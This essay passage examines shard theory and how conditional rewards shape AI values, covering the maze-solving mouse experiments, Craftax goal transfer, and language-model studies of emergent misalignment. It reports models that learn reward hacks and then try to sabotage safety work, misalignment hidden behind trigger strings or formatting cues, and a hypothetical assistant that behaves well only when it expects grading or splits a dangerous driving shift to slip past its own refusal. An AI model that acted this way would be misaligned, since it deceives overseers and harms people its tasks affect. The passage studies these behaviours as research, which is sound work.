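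The same test can detect an interest in grades if researchers vary what the assistant believes about grading. They could tell it that reviewers check only medical advice, or that they care mainly about transport safety. If its decision about the shift changes with what it is told, it valued the grade rather than anything about danger or medicines.

| Test | Separate values | One conditional rule | Pursuit of good grades |
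|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the parts that favour complying | Dangerous instructions still get more refusals | The distinction breaks down | The distinction breaks down |
| Make the exception stricter for medicines | Mainly medicines affected | All dangerous instructions affected | Depends on who seems to grade what |
| Present a danger unlike those in training | Probably complies | Refuses | Follows the expected grade |

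The account based on grades also predicts that an agent that tracks reward can change its behaviour without retraining. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who disputes Turner's view of reward, gives the example of a network that chooses between two levers. If it has no memory and only the left lever has ever given a reward, it will keep choosing left after the levers are swapped, unless it is retrained. A network that receives a record of its rewards as input, and has trained through many such swaps, will try the old lever a few times and then switch, although its weights stay fixed. The same policy-gradient method trains both networks, so even if it only strengthens what came before reward, it can produce a network that seeks reward.

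### Whether broad training removes proxies

Chan thinks that broader training makes this outcome more likely. On a narrow set of tasks, many features correlate with reward, and an agent can do well by pursuing any of them. As developers add tasks, fewer features still match reward perfectly. Training should then favour agents that pursue some representation of reward itself over agents that pursue imperfect correlates. Chan bases this partly on experiments in which rebalancing the groups in a training set and retraining was usually enough to remove many misleading features.

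The effect could be strong. If each proxy has an 80% chance of still matching reward each time developers add a new kind of task, about 11% of proxies will still match it after ten additions and about 1% after twenty. But this applies only to proxies that the agent pursues in every situation. An agent that uses one proxy for bookings and another for medicines loses no reward when the first fails on medicines. Adding tasks makes this arrangement more cumbersome, because the agent needs a suitable proxy for every kind of task, while a single representation of reward would work for all of them. Chan's argument therefore depends on whether training favours the more compact solution and whether it ever finds it.

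Turner replied that wolves with sniper rifles would leave more offspring than other wolves, but wolves have not evolved rifles because no series of mutations leads to them. Similarly, he argued, we cannot conclude from rewards for pleasing people alone that training will produce an agent that aims to please them. Many other agents would fit the same history, such as one that aims at human approval until next year and at something quite different afterwards. Turner added that trained agents often fall well short of the maximum reward even in training. For example, they still die in video games.

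Chan and Turner disagreed less than it seems from their argument. Chan had claimed only that the hypothesis deserved consideration, and thought reward-seeking was quite likely by default but nowhere near inevitable. Turner agreed that the hypothesis deserved consideration, but thought people had given it too much weight. He estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake, though he said he was confused about the matter.

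The difference matters when the target behavior is a rule with exceptions. An assistant that pursues good grades may follow both the rule and the exceptions reliably while it expects to be graded, then drop both when it doesn't. If it instead learned separate values for the rule and the exceptions, they should fail in different situations.

### Negotiation between shards

An agent might also begin with several values and later combine them. In *Shard Theory*, Udell expects large, capable shards to look for a common policy that each of them will follow whenever it is active. The policy has to satisfy every capable shard in the situations where that shard operates, but nothing determines what the policy does outside all of those situations. Udell compares this to people looking for a moral principle that gives the right answer in every case where they have an intuition.

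Udell thinks an agent whose shards negotiated perfectly would come close to maximising one blended utility function. If they negotiated badly, the agent might alternate between policies, like someone who carefully avoids the bar for weeks and then binges when something reminds them of alcohol. The same agent could therefore start with a patchwork of values and later develop a single conditional goal.

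A common policy would preserve both the assistant's rule and its exception in the situations where each was learned, but it would not determine how the assistant treats the exhausted driver. "Comply unless someone is in danger" and "comply unless a dose comes up" both satisfy a shard for serving travel companies and a shard for refusing overdoses. Because the two policies satisfy both shards equally well, negotiation would make the assistant more consistent without broadening the exception.

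Turner tells a more detailed story in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. His robot sometimes stops to look at nearby diamonds and so misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. Acquiring those first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards would have served both concerns better. To notice this, the robot has to predict how its own shards will affect its behavior. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when some are in sight. Such a person will mispredict their own behavior if they plan to walk past a bag of pretzels and leave the house but don't foresee wanting one. Once the robot understands itself well enough, its shards reach what Turner calls a *values handshake*, and it turns itself into an agent with one stable utility function that is active everywhere.

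Only the shards active at the time take part in this handshake, so it could leave out the exception. An assistant might reorganise its values while planning a year's timetables, when nothing dangerous is in view and its refusal-shard is inactive. A commenter under *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* raised a similar worry, expecting the final values to come mostly from the shards closest to the agent's reflective thinking. Safety properties would then resemble an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which a person works around without deciding that eating ice cream is morally valuable.

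Another commenter suggested treating reflection as a situation like any other, by having the system reflect during training and rewarding it for reaching the right conclusion. This follows directly from shard theory, and it would make the refusal-shard active during reflection as well as in talk about medicines. It would work only if the system's stated reflections were the ones that later governed its choices.

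### Shards that plan

Udell thinks shards that plan will completely bypass small shards that don't, rather than negotiate with them as equals, whenever the two conflict. Chan lists this among the theory's main claims and gives the example of a health shard that keeps a person away from the candy store, so that the candy shard never fires and earns no further rewards.

Chan illustrates the effect with a toy model in which each shard has a strength, expressed as a logit, and the agent follows stronger shards more often. If two shards are equally strong, the agent follows each half the time. If later rewards add 2 to one shard's logit, the agent follows the other 12% of the time, and if they add 5, less than 1% of the time, even though the other shard's logit has not changed. The effect depends on continued training. If the network's weights are fixed, the weaker shard keeps its strength and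 may still take over if its situation arises. Chan was undecided whether agents become more coherent through this sort of takeover or because shards merge.

The assistant's tendency to refuse seems more vulnerable than its tendency to comply. It earns rewards for complying on long, varied tasks that require planning, but may need only one sentence to earn rewards for refusing. When the coach company asks for the nineteen-hour shift, a planning shard might split it into three bookings under different route numbers, none of which looks dangerous enough to trigger a refusal. This would not require any intention to deceive, because the assistant was rewarded for plans that completed the task.

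### Soares on reflection

Nate Soares's first objection to Turner's story about the robot was that training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent machine that steers towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, the developers would have to add harder tasks, and the rewards for those would promote other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner replied that his robot already faced such tasks and agreed that it would acquire other shards as well.

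Soares's objection about reflection bears more directly on a rule with exceptions. He argued that the values an agent ends up with depend heavily on how it resolves its internal conflicts. For example, most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this could conclude that distant people deserve as much concern as those nearby, or that people nearby deserve no more concern than abstract ones. Soares added that the strength of a feeling does not show whether it will survive reflection, since a person may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and still come to side with a faint unease about it.

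Turner answered that an agent judges a possible change to its values by the values it has at the time. If the robot mainly wants diamonds when it considers a new goal, it will reject any goal it expects to lead to fewer diamonds. He agreed that strength in one context is not enough for a shard to last, and thought it must also be active in a broad range of contexts and during reflection. He thought a shard could disappear by conflicting directly with other powerful shards. Shards that merely compete for resources can trade, so a shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples might each take the comets that suit it best. He still considered Soares's worry legitimate.

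An assistant that reflects on its behavior might notice that it refuses to recommend overdoses but agrees to schedule exhausted drivers. It could become consistent by extending the exception to drivers or by dropping it for medicines. Turner's answer gives some reassurance about the rule of complying, which is active in most situations and probably during reflection too. It gives less reassurance about the exception, because a shard for complying and a shard for refusing favor opposite responses to the same instruction. On Turner's account, such direct conflict can remove the weaker shard.

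The shards might still reach a bargain. If 2% of instructions are dangerous, the compliance shard gives up only 2% of the instructions it covers by leaving the exception alone, whereas the refusal shard would lose all of its instructions if the exception disappeared. The exception therefore has a fair chance of lasting if the shards negotiate, but it probably won't last if the strongest one takes over.

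### From heuristics to an agent

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained that shard theory does not explain the part that interested him, which was how simple heuristics combine into larger units that pursue goals more and more deliberately. He considered it hardly a theory, since many machine-learning researchers already assume that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He thought shard theorists were so determined to refute the picture of a rational maximiser that they had neglected how rational agents emerge from shards. In his example, an ordinary concern for other people's welfare can grow into the pursuit of the greatest total welfare by whatever means work best.

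Another participant in the discussion pointed out a gap in the theory. It starts with simple rules, such as approaching a nearby diamond, and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. The original question was how a set of crude rules becomes a rational agent, and the theory seems to raise the same question again about each shard.

Turner agreed there was a substantial gap but denied ignoring it, and pointed to his story about the robot. He also thought Ngo had understated what was new about shard theory. In his view, people usually assume that networks contain a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about how interlocking rules gradually build up intelligence. He had unpublished ideas, including a sketch of how shards might plan and reflect, but he had burned out and wanted experimental results before more theory.

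The missing account would have to explain which value absorbs the other. The assistant's refusal to recommend overdoses might grow into a general concern for people's safety and welfare, and it might then follow operators' instructions mainly because doing so usually helps someone. Or its compliance might grow into a general aim of giving operators what they want, and it would then refuse overdoses only because most operators don't want to poison their customers. Either assistant would have a single goal and would have earned every reward in training. But if an operator did want something dangerous, the first would refuse and the second would comply.

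The rival accounts do not fill the gap. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that an account based on what training selects leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. It also says those motives will probably keep changing after deployment, especially once AI systems have better memory, communicate more with one another and have some control over their own learning.

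## Evidence from maze-solving and other small agents

Turner stopped writing theory partly because he had not confirmed one of his basic suspicions, that real trained systems develop several shards tied to different situations. He later said he had found evidence for this in a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. Shard theorists cite the maze experiment more than any other.

### A mouse trained near one corner

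Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network that Turner's team studied. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* examines cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. The network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. It has about 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it receives an image of the whole maze at every step. Training used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and continued until the mouse reached the cheese almost every time.

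Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen such networks, with the cheese always in the top-right square for one, somewhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares for another, and so on up to 15 by 15. They then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square went to the corner wherever the cheese was. Networks trained with larger regions found the cheese more often, but they still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

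In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, examined the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. They ran it in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, so the mouse could choose between them. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the rest, it often went to the corner and sometimes reached neither.

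In this experiment, cheese earned a reward of 10 wherever it was, and the corner was only a proxy that was correlated with the cheese in training. So the experiment can show that a single reward produces several goals, as in Turner's story about the diamond robot, but it doesn't test what happens when the reward depends on the situation. To test that, the developers could reward the mouse for reaching cheese in mazes with grey walls, penalise it for doing so in mazes with green walls, and then see what it does when the walls are blue. Neither this study nor its follow-ups did this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a newer version of the maze in which the mouse also earns the same reward for cheese wherever it is.

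### Which goal wins in which maze

The layout of the maze helps predict whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, so its choice is not purely random. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model to three features of each maze, and it correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the model made about 38% fewer errors.

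All three features are distances, and in this network a shorter distance made the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

| Distance | Accuracy without this feature | Networks in which a shorter distance favoured the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| From the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line | 75.9% | 13 of 13 |
| From the fork to the cheese, in steps | 81.9% | 13 of 13 |
| From the fork to the cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% | 9 of 13 |

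Whether the mouse went for the cheese depended most on how close the cheese was to the top-right corner. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese on the right-hand side, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese near its starting point. The third step of the shard-theory argument predicts this. Every reward in training came near that corner, and the tendency to seek cheese weakens as the cheese gets further from it.

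An agent that wants cheese as soon as possible should count the steps to it, not the straight-line distance through walls. If the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still affects the mouse's behavior, the sight of nearby cheese may trigger its cheese-seeking much as the sight of a pouch triggers the baby's reaching.

The effect of visual closeness is also the least certain. The two distances from the fork to the cheese have a correlation of 0.89, so it is hard to tell their effects apart. In a follow-up post, team member Peli Grietzer and Turner were confident about the other two features but believed only weakly in this one, because dropping it did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The effect was absent or reversed in four of the thirteen networks. Mini and colleagues are cautious about it in their appendix, but in the main text they present it as a sign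 that visual closeness activates the goal.

The follow-up also discarded a fourth feature, the distance from the fork to the corner. In the team's first report, the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when this distance was greater, which was the opposite of what the team had expected. Grietzer found that the distance by itself did not help predict the mouse's choice, and that it helped only in combinations where its effect changed direction. He and Turner concluded that the apparent effect was a statistical artefact.

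Even the two well-supported effects do not require separate values. Grietzer described a single utility function that might produce both. The mouse would gain some utility each turn for being near the top-right corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese. It would prefer earlier gains to later ones and would not know that the cheese ends the episode. Grietzer doubted that this model would survive detailed testing but thought it deserved "a fair shot". He also pointed out that data about one fork per maze cannot show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves. Such changes would count against a single stable utility function.

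Describing the mouse as having one goal for cheese and one for the corner is also too simple. In some mazes it settles well below the corner, even when it has ignored the cheese. The team had expected to find those two goals and dismissed such cases as exceptions until late in the project, when they decided the mouse's goals were richer. They may be right, but without the procedure for finding shards that Chan asked for, the theory could have fit almost any number of goals.

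### Changing the goal from inside

About halfway through the network, 128 *channels* each contain a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that have high values at the cheese's position. They then set one of the 32,768 numbers in these grids to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better than changing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other circuits for finding cheese.

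The eleven channels might also carry other information, such as the position of walls. To check, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese. The difference between the two conditions was smaller across all squares of the maze, where the probabilities of the mouse's moves shifted by an average of 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place.

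The team also suppressed cheese-seeking. They recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with the cheese present and again with it removed, then subtracted the difference at every later step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability that the mouse turned towards the cheese at the fork fell from 81% to 3%, and it usually went towards the top right instead. They made the top-right corner more attractive with a similar method, and could apply both changes together without weakening either.

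This experiment resembles the test in which researchers silence one value and check whether another survives. The mouse still headed for the corner after it stopped seeking cheese, but this is weak evidence for two separate values because the subtraction probably made the mouse unable to see the cheese. In many mazes the altered network behaved just as the normal network did when there was no cheese, and adding the difference instead of subtracting it did not make the mouse seek cheese more. A mouse with the single rule "go to the cheese if it is close enough, otherwise go to the corner" would also go to the corner if it could not see the cheese. A better test would silence only the circuits that turn a sighting of cheese into a move towards it.

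The opposite test would remove the attraction of the corner and check whether the mouse still pursued the cheese. Mini and colleagues tried subtracting the change that had made the corner more attractive, but to their surprise the mouse was no less likely to go there. They showed that they could influence the two tendencies separately, but not that each could exist without the other.

### Predictions made in advance

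The team wrote down predictions as they worked. Before they published any results, Turner invited others to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which he posted under his forum name, TurnTrout. He promised to publish the findings whether or not they confirmed his hunches. This makes the maze study a much fairer test than the cases of the drowning child and Milgram's participants, where everyone already knew the outcome. The test was not entirely blind, however, because the team had formed some of its ideas about the mouse by watching videos from the original experiment.

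Before the project began, Turner proposed a behavioural experiment to test whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after controlling for the number of steps. He expected that it would, based on shard theory. The first analysis found that it did, and the team reported the result as a success for the theory. After the follow-up analysis, Turner said he would no longer have made it a headline result.

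The team also expected the mouse to choose cheese more often when the fork was near the corner, because such forks resembled those in training, but the data did not support this. Turner had a hunch that altering one number could redirect the mouse, and it did, but he tried it before writing down a prediction. The questionnaire does not include the team's own answers, which he promised for a later post.

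Other people's forecasts varied widely. One person gave an 80% chance that the network would plan around a single objective. Another gave 10% to a single objective and 60% to several goals that depended on context, and a third was 99% sure that the network would work in a stranger way than either.

Several forecasts were good. One commenter, who had talked to the team about its results but tried to set that aside, expected the mouse to head for the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese. The commenter also expected straight-line distance to matter more than the number of steps. Another forecaster gave a 90% chance that the mouse would favour cheese near the corner and a 70% chance that it would favour cheese visually close to the fork. That forecaster gave only a 35% chance that a fork near the corner would make the mouse more likely to choose cheese, which was a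 better forecast than the team's.

The network's architecture may explain why the effect of visual closeness was predictable without shard theory. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines each part of the image only with its immediate surroundings. Information about the cheese therefore spreads a short distance at each layer, regardless of walls. If this is why visual closeness matters, the history of reward may have little to do with it. The effect of the corner is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the architecture favours one corner over the others.

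### How near the cheese must be

A later study of the same network, the one that left open how to define a shard, measured how far the influence of the cheese extends. The study, a project for an AI safety course, compared the mouse's preferred direction with and without cheese on every square of a 15 by 15 maze with all the walls removed. Adding cheese changed the preferred direction on nearby squares but made almost no difference on distant ones. When the cheese was in the bottom-left corner, its effect on the later layers of the network had mostly faded about four squares away along the diagonal.

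A simple classifier could tell from the activity in almost any layer whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was. It was still right 90% of the time at the last stage, where the network chooses a move, though the author had expected the later layers to lose information about distant cheese. The network therefore represents cheese that it does not pursue. An assistant could likewise represent the danger of a nineteen-hour driving shift and still schedule the driver for it.

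The small effect of distant cheese fits the idea that a value is active only in certain contexts, but these mazes were very unlike those in training. Without walls or cheese, the mouse headed for the top-right corner only when it was near the other edges and corners, and it had no clear preference in the middle. Distant cheese may have had little effect partly because the mazes were so unfamiliar that none of the network's usual tendencies worked properly. The study covered only one network and one size of maze.

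### Whether a stronger agent would find the cheese

A commenter on Grietzer's post argued that the network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents. As agents improved, the commenter expected, describing them as pursuing the cheese would become simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of shards. Turner replied that the network was already strong for this task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. He also thought an agent could weigh consequences carefully without pursuing the same objective in every situation.

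The commenter then proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains one network to model the environment and another to choose actions. The commenter expected DreamerV3, given the same training mazes, to learn faster and to find the cheese more often when it could be anywhere. The commenter offered an even bet that it would succeed more than 90% of the time, and gave a 20% chance that it would succeed more than 99% of the time. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%, but not by a modest improvement on the 69% in the team's first report.

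They disagreed less than their general positions suggest. A success rate of 85% would have fitted both forecasts, and 95% would have surprised Turner only somewhat. Turner also thought the result would matter little for shard theory's claims about language models. In 2023, developers often trained these models with PPO or a similar method, and the models were improving largely because of more data and more parameters.

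The commenter also predicted that a small change in training would produce an agent that simply sought cheese. For example, the developers could put the cheese in any of 25 squares scattered across the maze. Turner thought there was a good chance that this change would produce something closer to a general desire for cheese. But he did not expect the same from many other small changes, because even the network trained with cheese in a 15 by 15 region sometimes went to the corner.

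Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues partly supports the commenter. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the far end in training, the agent learns to run to the end and often skips a coin placed elsewhere. When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin.

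The policy-gradient formula may explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. If we treat collecting the coin as a single action with probability $p$, and only that action earns reward, the average update towards it is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Suppose the agent collects the coin in 99.9% of ordinary levels and 50% of the unusual ones. The ordinary levels then contribute 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, and the unusual levels contribute 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. The unusual levels make up only 2% of the training but have about five times as much influence on what the agent learns next.

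The mouse's tendency to head for the corner may last longer than the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, because heading for the corner rarely loses the mouse any reward in training. As long as the cheese is always in the top-right region, the mouse can go there first and then look for the cheese. In CoinRun, however, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level gets no reward for it.

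Like the unusual CoinRun levels, rare examples of refusal could have a large effect on an assistant that refuses only some of the time.

### Moving goals between networks

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) studies an agent with more to do than the mouse, which had only one thing to find. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, where it gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Its network is a transformer, the type used in most language models, with about five million adjustable parameters. It chooses its moves based on recent observations.

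The researcher first looked for an internal representation of the agent's current goal, such as the next item it would collect. Simple classifiers could predict the goal from the network's activity, but they did about as well from the game screen alone, so the network did not seem to represent the goal separately. Attempts to change the goal by altering the network's activity, as Turner's team had done with the mouse, also failed.

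Changing the network's parameters worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent a little further, each with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows or only for making torches, then found the parameters that had changed most in a copy and transferred just those to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the five million parameters was enough to make the original agent perform as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

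The numbers that mattered for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, as one might expect for such similar tasks. In most cases the researcher could also transfer the numbers for two tasks together, and the agent would then pursue both.

The researcher suggested that the retraining might have strengthened shards the agent already had, such as habits that help it collect coal, but called the evidence inconclusive. The agent seemed to have a set of reflexes for each goal and no general ability to plan towards whichever goal it was given. This is closer to shard theory than to a planner with one replaceable objective. However, the retraining penalised large changes to the network, which may partly explain why changing so few numbers was enough. Adding a new tendency to an agent is also easier than showing that its original tendencies were separate.

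Each copy received one kind of reward throughout its extra training, so the experiment did not test conditional reward either. The ordinary game comes a little closer, because an achievement such as killing a cow earns reward only the first time the agent completes it in an episode. The researcher did not measure whether the agent had learned this condition. It would be hard to tell from how often the agent kills cows, since killing more of them can still help it survive and earn other rewards.

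## Evidence from language models trained differently in different contexts

The mouse earned the same reward wherever it found its cheese. Researchers have come closer to conditional reward with language models, for instance by rewarding cheating in programming tasks and good conduct in conversation. Most of these experiments use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model already trained on a huge body of text is trained further on a smaller set of written answers. The formula for how a lesson spreads still applies, but somebody else usually wrote the answers, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model produced itself.

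What a model learns in one setting can spread to other settings or to other behaviours. A model that learns to give bad medical advice in one setting may give it in others, or it may also begin to lie about history. Shard theory makes predictions mainly about the spread to other settings, and much less about which other behaviours change along with the rewarded one.

### Cheating in code and good conduct in chat

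MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used real reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They began with a model trained on text about *reward hacks*, ways of earning reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. They then trained it in programming environments where such hacks worked, and it learned to use them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that the model began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, including by trying to sabotage safety work.

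MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training on prompts that resembled chat, with rewards based on human feedback. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some *agentic* tests, where a model carries out a task with tools instead of only answering.

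This experiment comes closest of all these to conditional reward in real reinforcement learning. Reward favoured cheating in the programming environments and good conduct in the conversations, and a model can easily tell the two apart. Shard theory predicted that the safety training would work best in situations like chat, which is the first of the six predictions for a rule with exceptions. It did not predict how much misalignment would remain elsewhere. The 70% figure is the highest among the tests, not the average. Many researchers would have expected the same pattern without shard theory, because the safety training contained no agentic tasks.

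Shard theory did not predict that cheating on tests would lead to sabotage. The experiment also does not show that the model had two values, since one conditional rule ("behave well in conversations") would produce the same results. The safety-training comparison included none of the tests that could distinguish these explanations, such as silencing one tendency to see whether the other remains.

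### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues had already found a similar spread with supervised fine-tuning. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Most later studies use the same test, in which the model answers eight open-ended questions, including one about how to make a quick buck, and another language model grades the answers.

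Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked programming. Shard theory predicted this difference, because the prompts that evoked programming were more like the training examples. The theory is compatible with the 20% but did not predict it. The formula allows training on code to change answers about money if the same parameters make misconduct more likely in both, but nothing in the 2022 essays implies that they do. Shard theorists could more easily have explained a model that learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same.

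The effect can also depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained most of the reversal. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the content, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. Perhaps the models had partly tied their behaviour to answer length, which no developer would have chosen to separate two values.

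### Misconduct behind a cue

Several studies deliberately tied the bad examples to a cue. In another 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for answers in an unusual format. The answers to those 90 questions matched Adolf Hitler's biography (the favourite composer was Wagner, for example). The model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when a question asked for that format, it sometimes claimed to be Hitler and also gave misaligned answers on other subjects. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a special string of characters and 6,000 examples of secure code that did not. The model gave misaligned answers only when the string was present.

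These experiments are supervised versions of conditional reward, and their results match what shard theory predicts. They are easy tests, though, because the string perfectly separates the two kinds of example and has no other meaning.

Dubiński and colleagues used more natural cues. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on thousands of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They asked each test question in an ordinary version and in a version about fish or the sea, such as how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry". In other experiments, they trained models on insecure code and helpful conversations, either mixed together or one after the other, and tested them with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

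| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
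| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

Shard theory predicted the boundary in the recipe experiment but not the model's behavior inside it, where the model gave bad advice about money and entertainment although its only bad examples were recipes. The same is true of the code experiments. If a narrow exception to a rule worked the same way, the exception's cue might change many aspects of an assistant's behavior.

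When the cue was present, misalignment rose on average with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The linear model cannot explain this fall, because in that model a larger share of bad examples should never reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues checked the result by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference was too large to be chance.

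The last row of the table is weaker evidence for situation-bound values than it may seem. Only 0.41% of answers were misaligned with the cue, compared with the 22% to 25% that the mixed training produced in the same model, though Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that the cue still made misaligned answers about ten times as common. The 10,000 conversations removed nearly all the misalignment from answers formatted as Python strings, even though the conversations contained no such strings. The safety training generalised further here than in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because a question with an odd format is still a conversation, while an agentic task is not.

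### A cue without a contrast

All these training sets contained good examples as well as bad ones, so the models could learn the boundary from the contrast. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models on bad medical advice alone, and every prompt asked for an answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when test prompts included the same instruction, and at most 1% of the time without it.

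This is weaker evidence than it seems against the linear model, in which a cue that is always present should get only half the credit, like the supervisor's badge. Half of an increase in logits can be a much smaller share of the increase in percentage. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 0.1% of the time before the training (a logit of −6.9), and 22.8% of the time with the cue afterwards (a logit of −1.2). If half of this increase in logits remains without the cue, the logit is about −4.1, so only 1.7% of the answers should be misaligned. Saxena found 0% for that model. The same calculation gives 1.2% for each of two other models, for which Saxena found 0.2% and 1.0%. If the guess of 0.1% is right, the cue received almost all the credit in the first model, about 86% in the second and about half in the third, so the even split fits only one of them.

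The division of credit depended on the subject of the training examples. When the examples contained risky financial advice, the model with the highest rate of misaligned answers gave them 40% of the time with the cue and 16.25% without it. An even split would give about 2.5% without the cue. Saxena suggests that ideas about investment and risk occur throughout a model's general knowledge, so what it learns about them is harder to confine to contexts with the cue. Shard theory is compatible with this explanation, but no one could have calculated the difference from the training examples.

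The models also responded to new versions of the cue. Saxena trained one of them on harmful answers to requests that told it to begin with "it looks like a duck". In testing, "it quacks like a duck" produced misaligned answers 23.8% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the original phrase, so the behaviour did not depend on the exact wording. Saxena worked alone, used supervised fine-tuning that changed only a small set of added parameters, and does not know whether training the whole network would have the same effect.

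### Good conduct that spread from medicine

Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to test whether good behaviour also spreads. They generated conversations that called for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains, such as health and law. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. Compared with a model given the same amount of training on the usual data, this one did better on 44 of 53 other tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and performance declined significantly on three.

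In another run, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test that tempts models to cheat at impossible programming tasks, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a test of whether a model's written reasoning is deceptive, its honesty score rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the conversations from all domains but rewarded general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement on the tests they chose, so the conversations alone did not cause the improvement. Greater caution explains only part of the improvement. The model with the fifteen traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%, but where neither refused, the model with the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

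In the health experiment, rewards for honest advice about medicines reduced cheating in code. This is strong evidence against the version of shard theory in which a value operates only in the kind of situation where reward created it. It is not evidence against the version that distinguishes kinds of reward, because Jagadeesh and colleagues did not reward dishonesty outside medicine. Their training was closer to consistent reward for honesty, which should produce a broad tendency to be honest. Shard theory can accommodate the result in this way, but it did not predict that training in one domain would be enough to produce that tendency.

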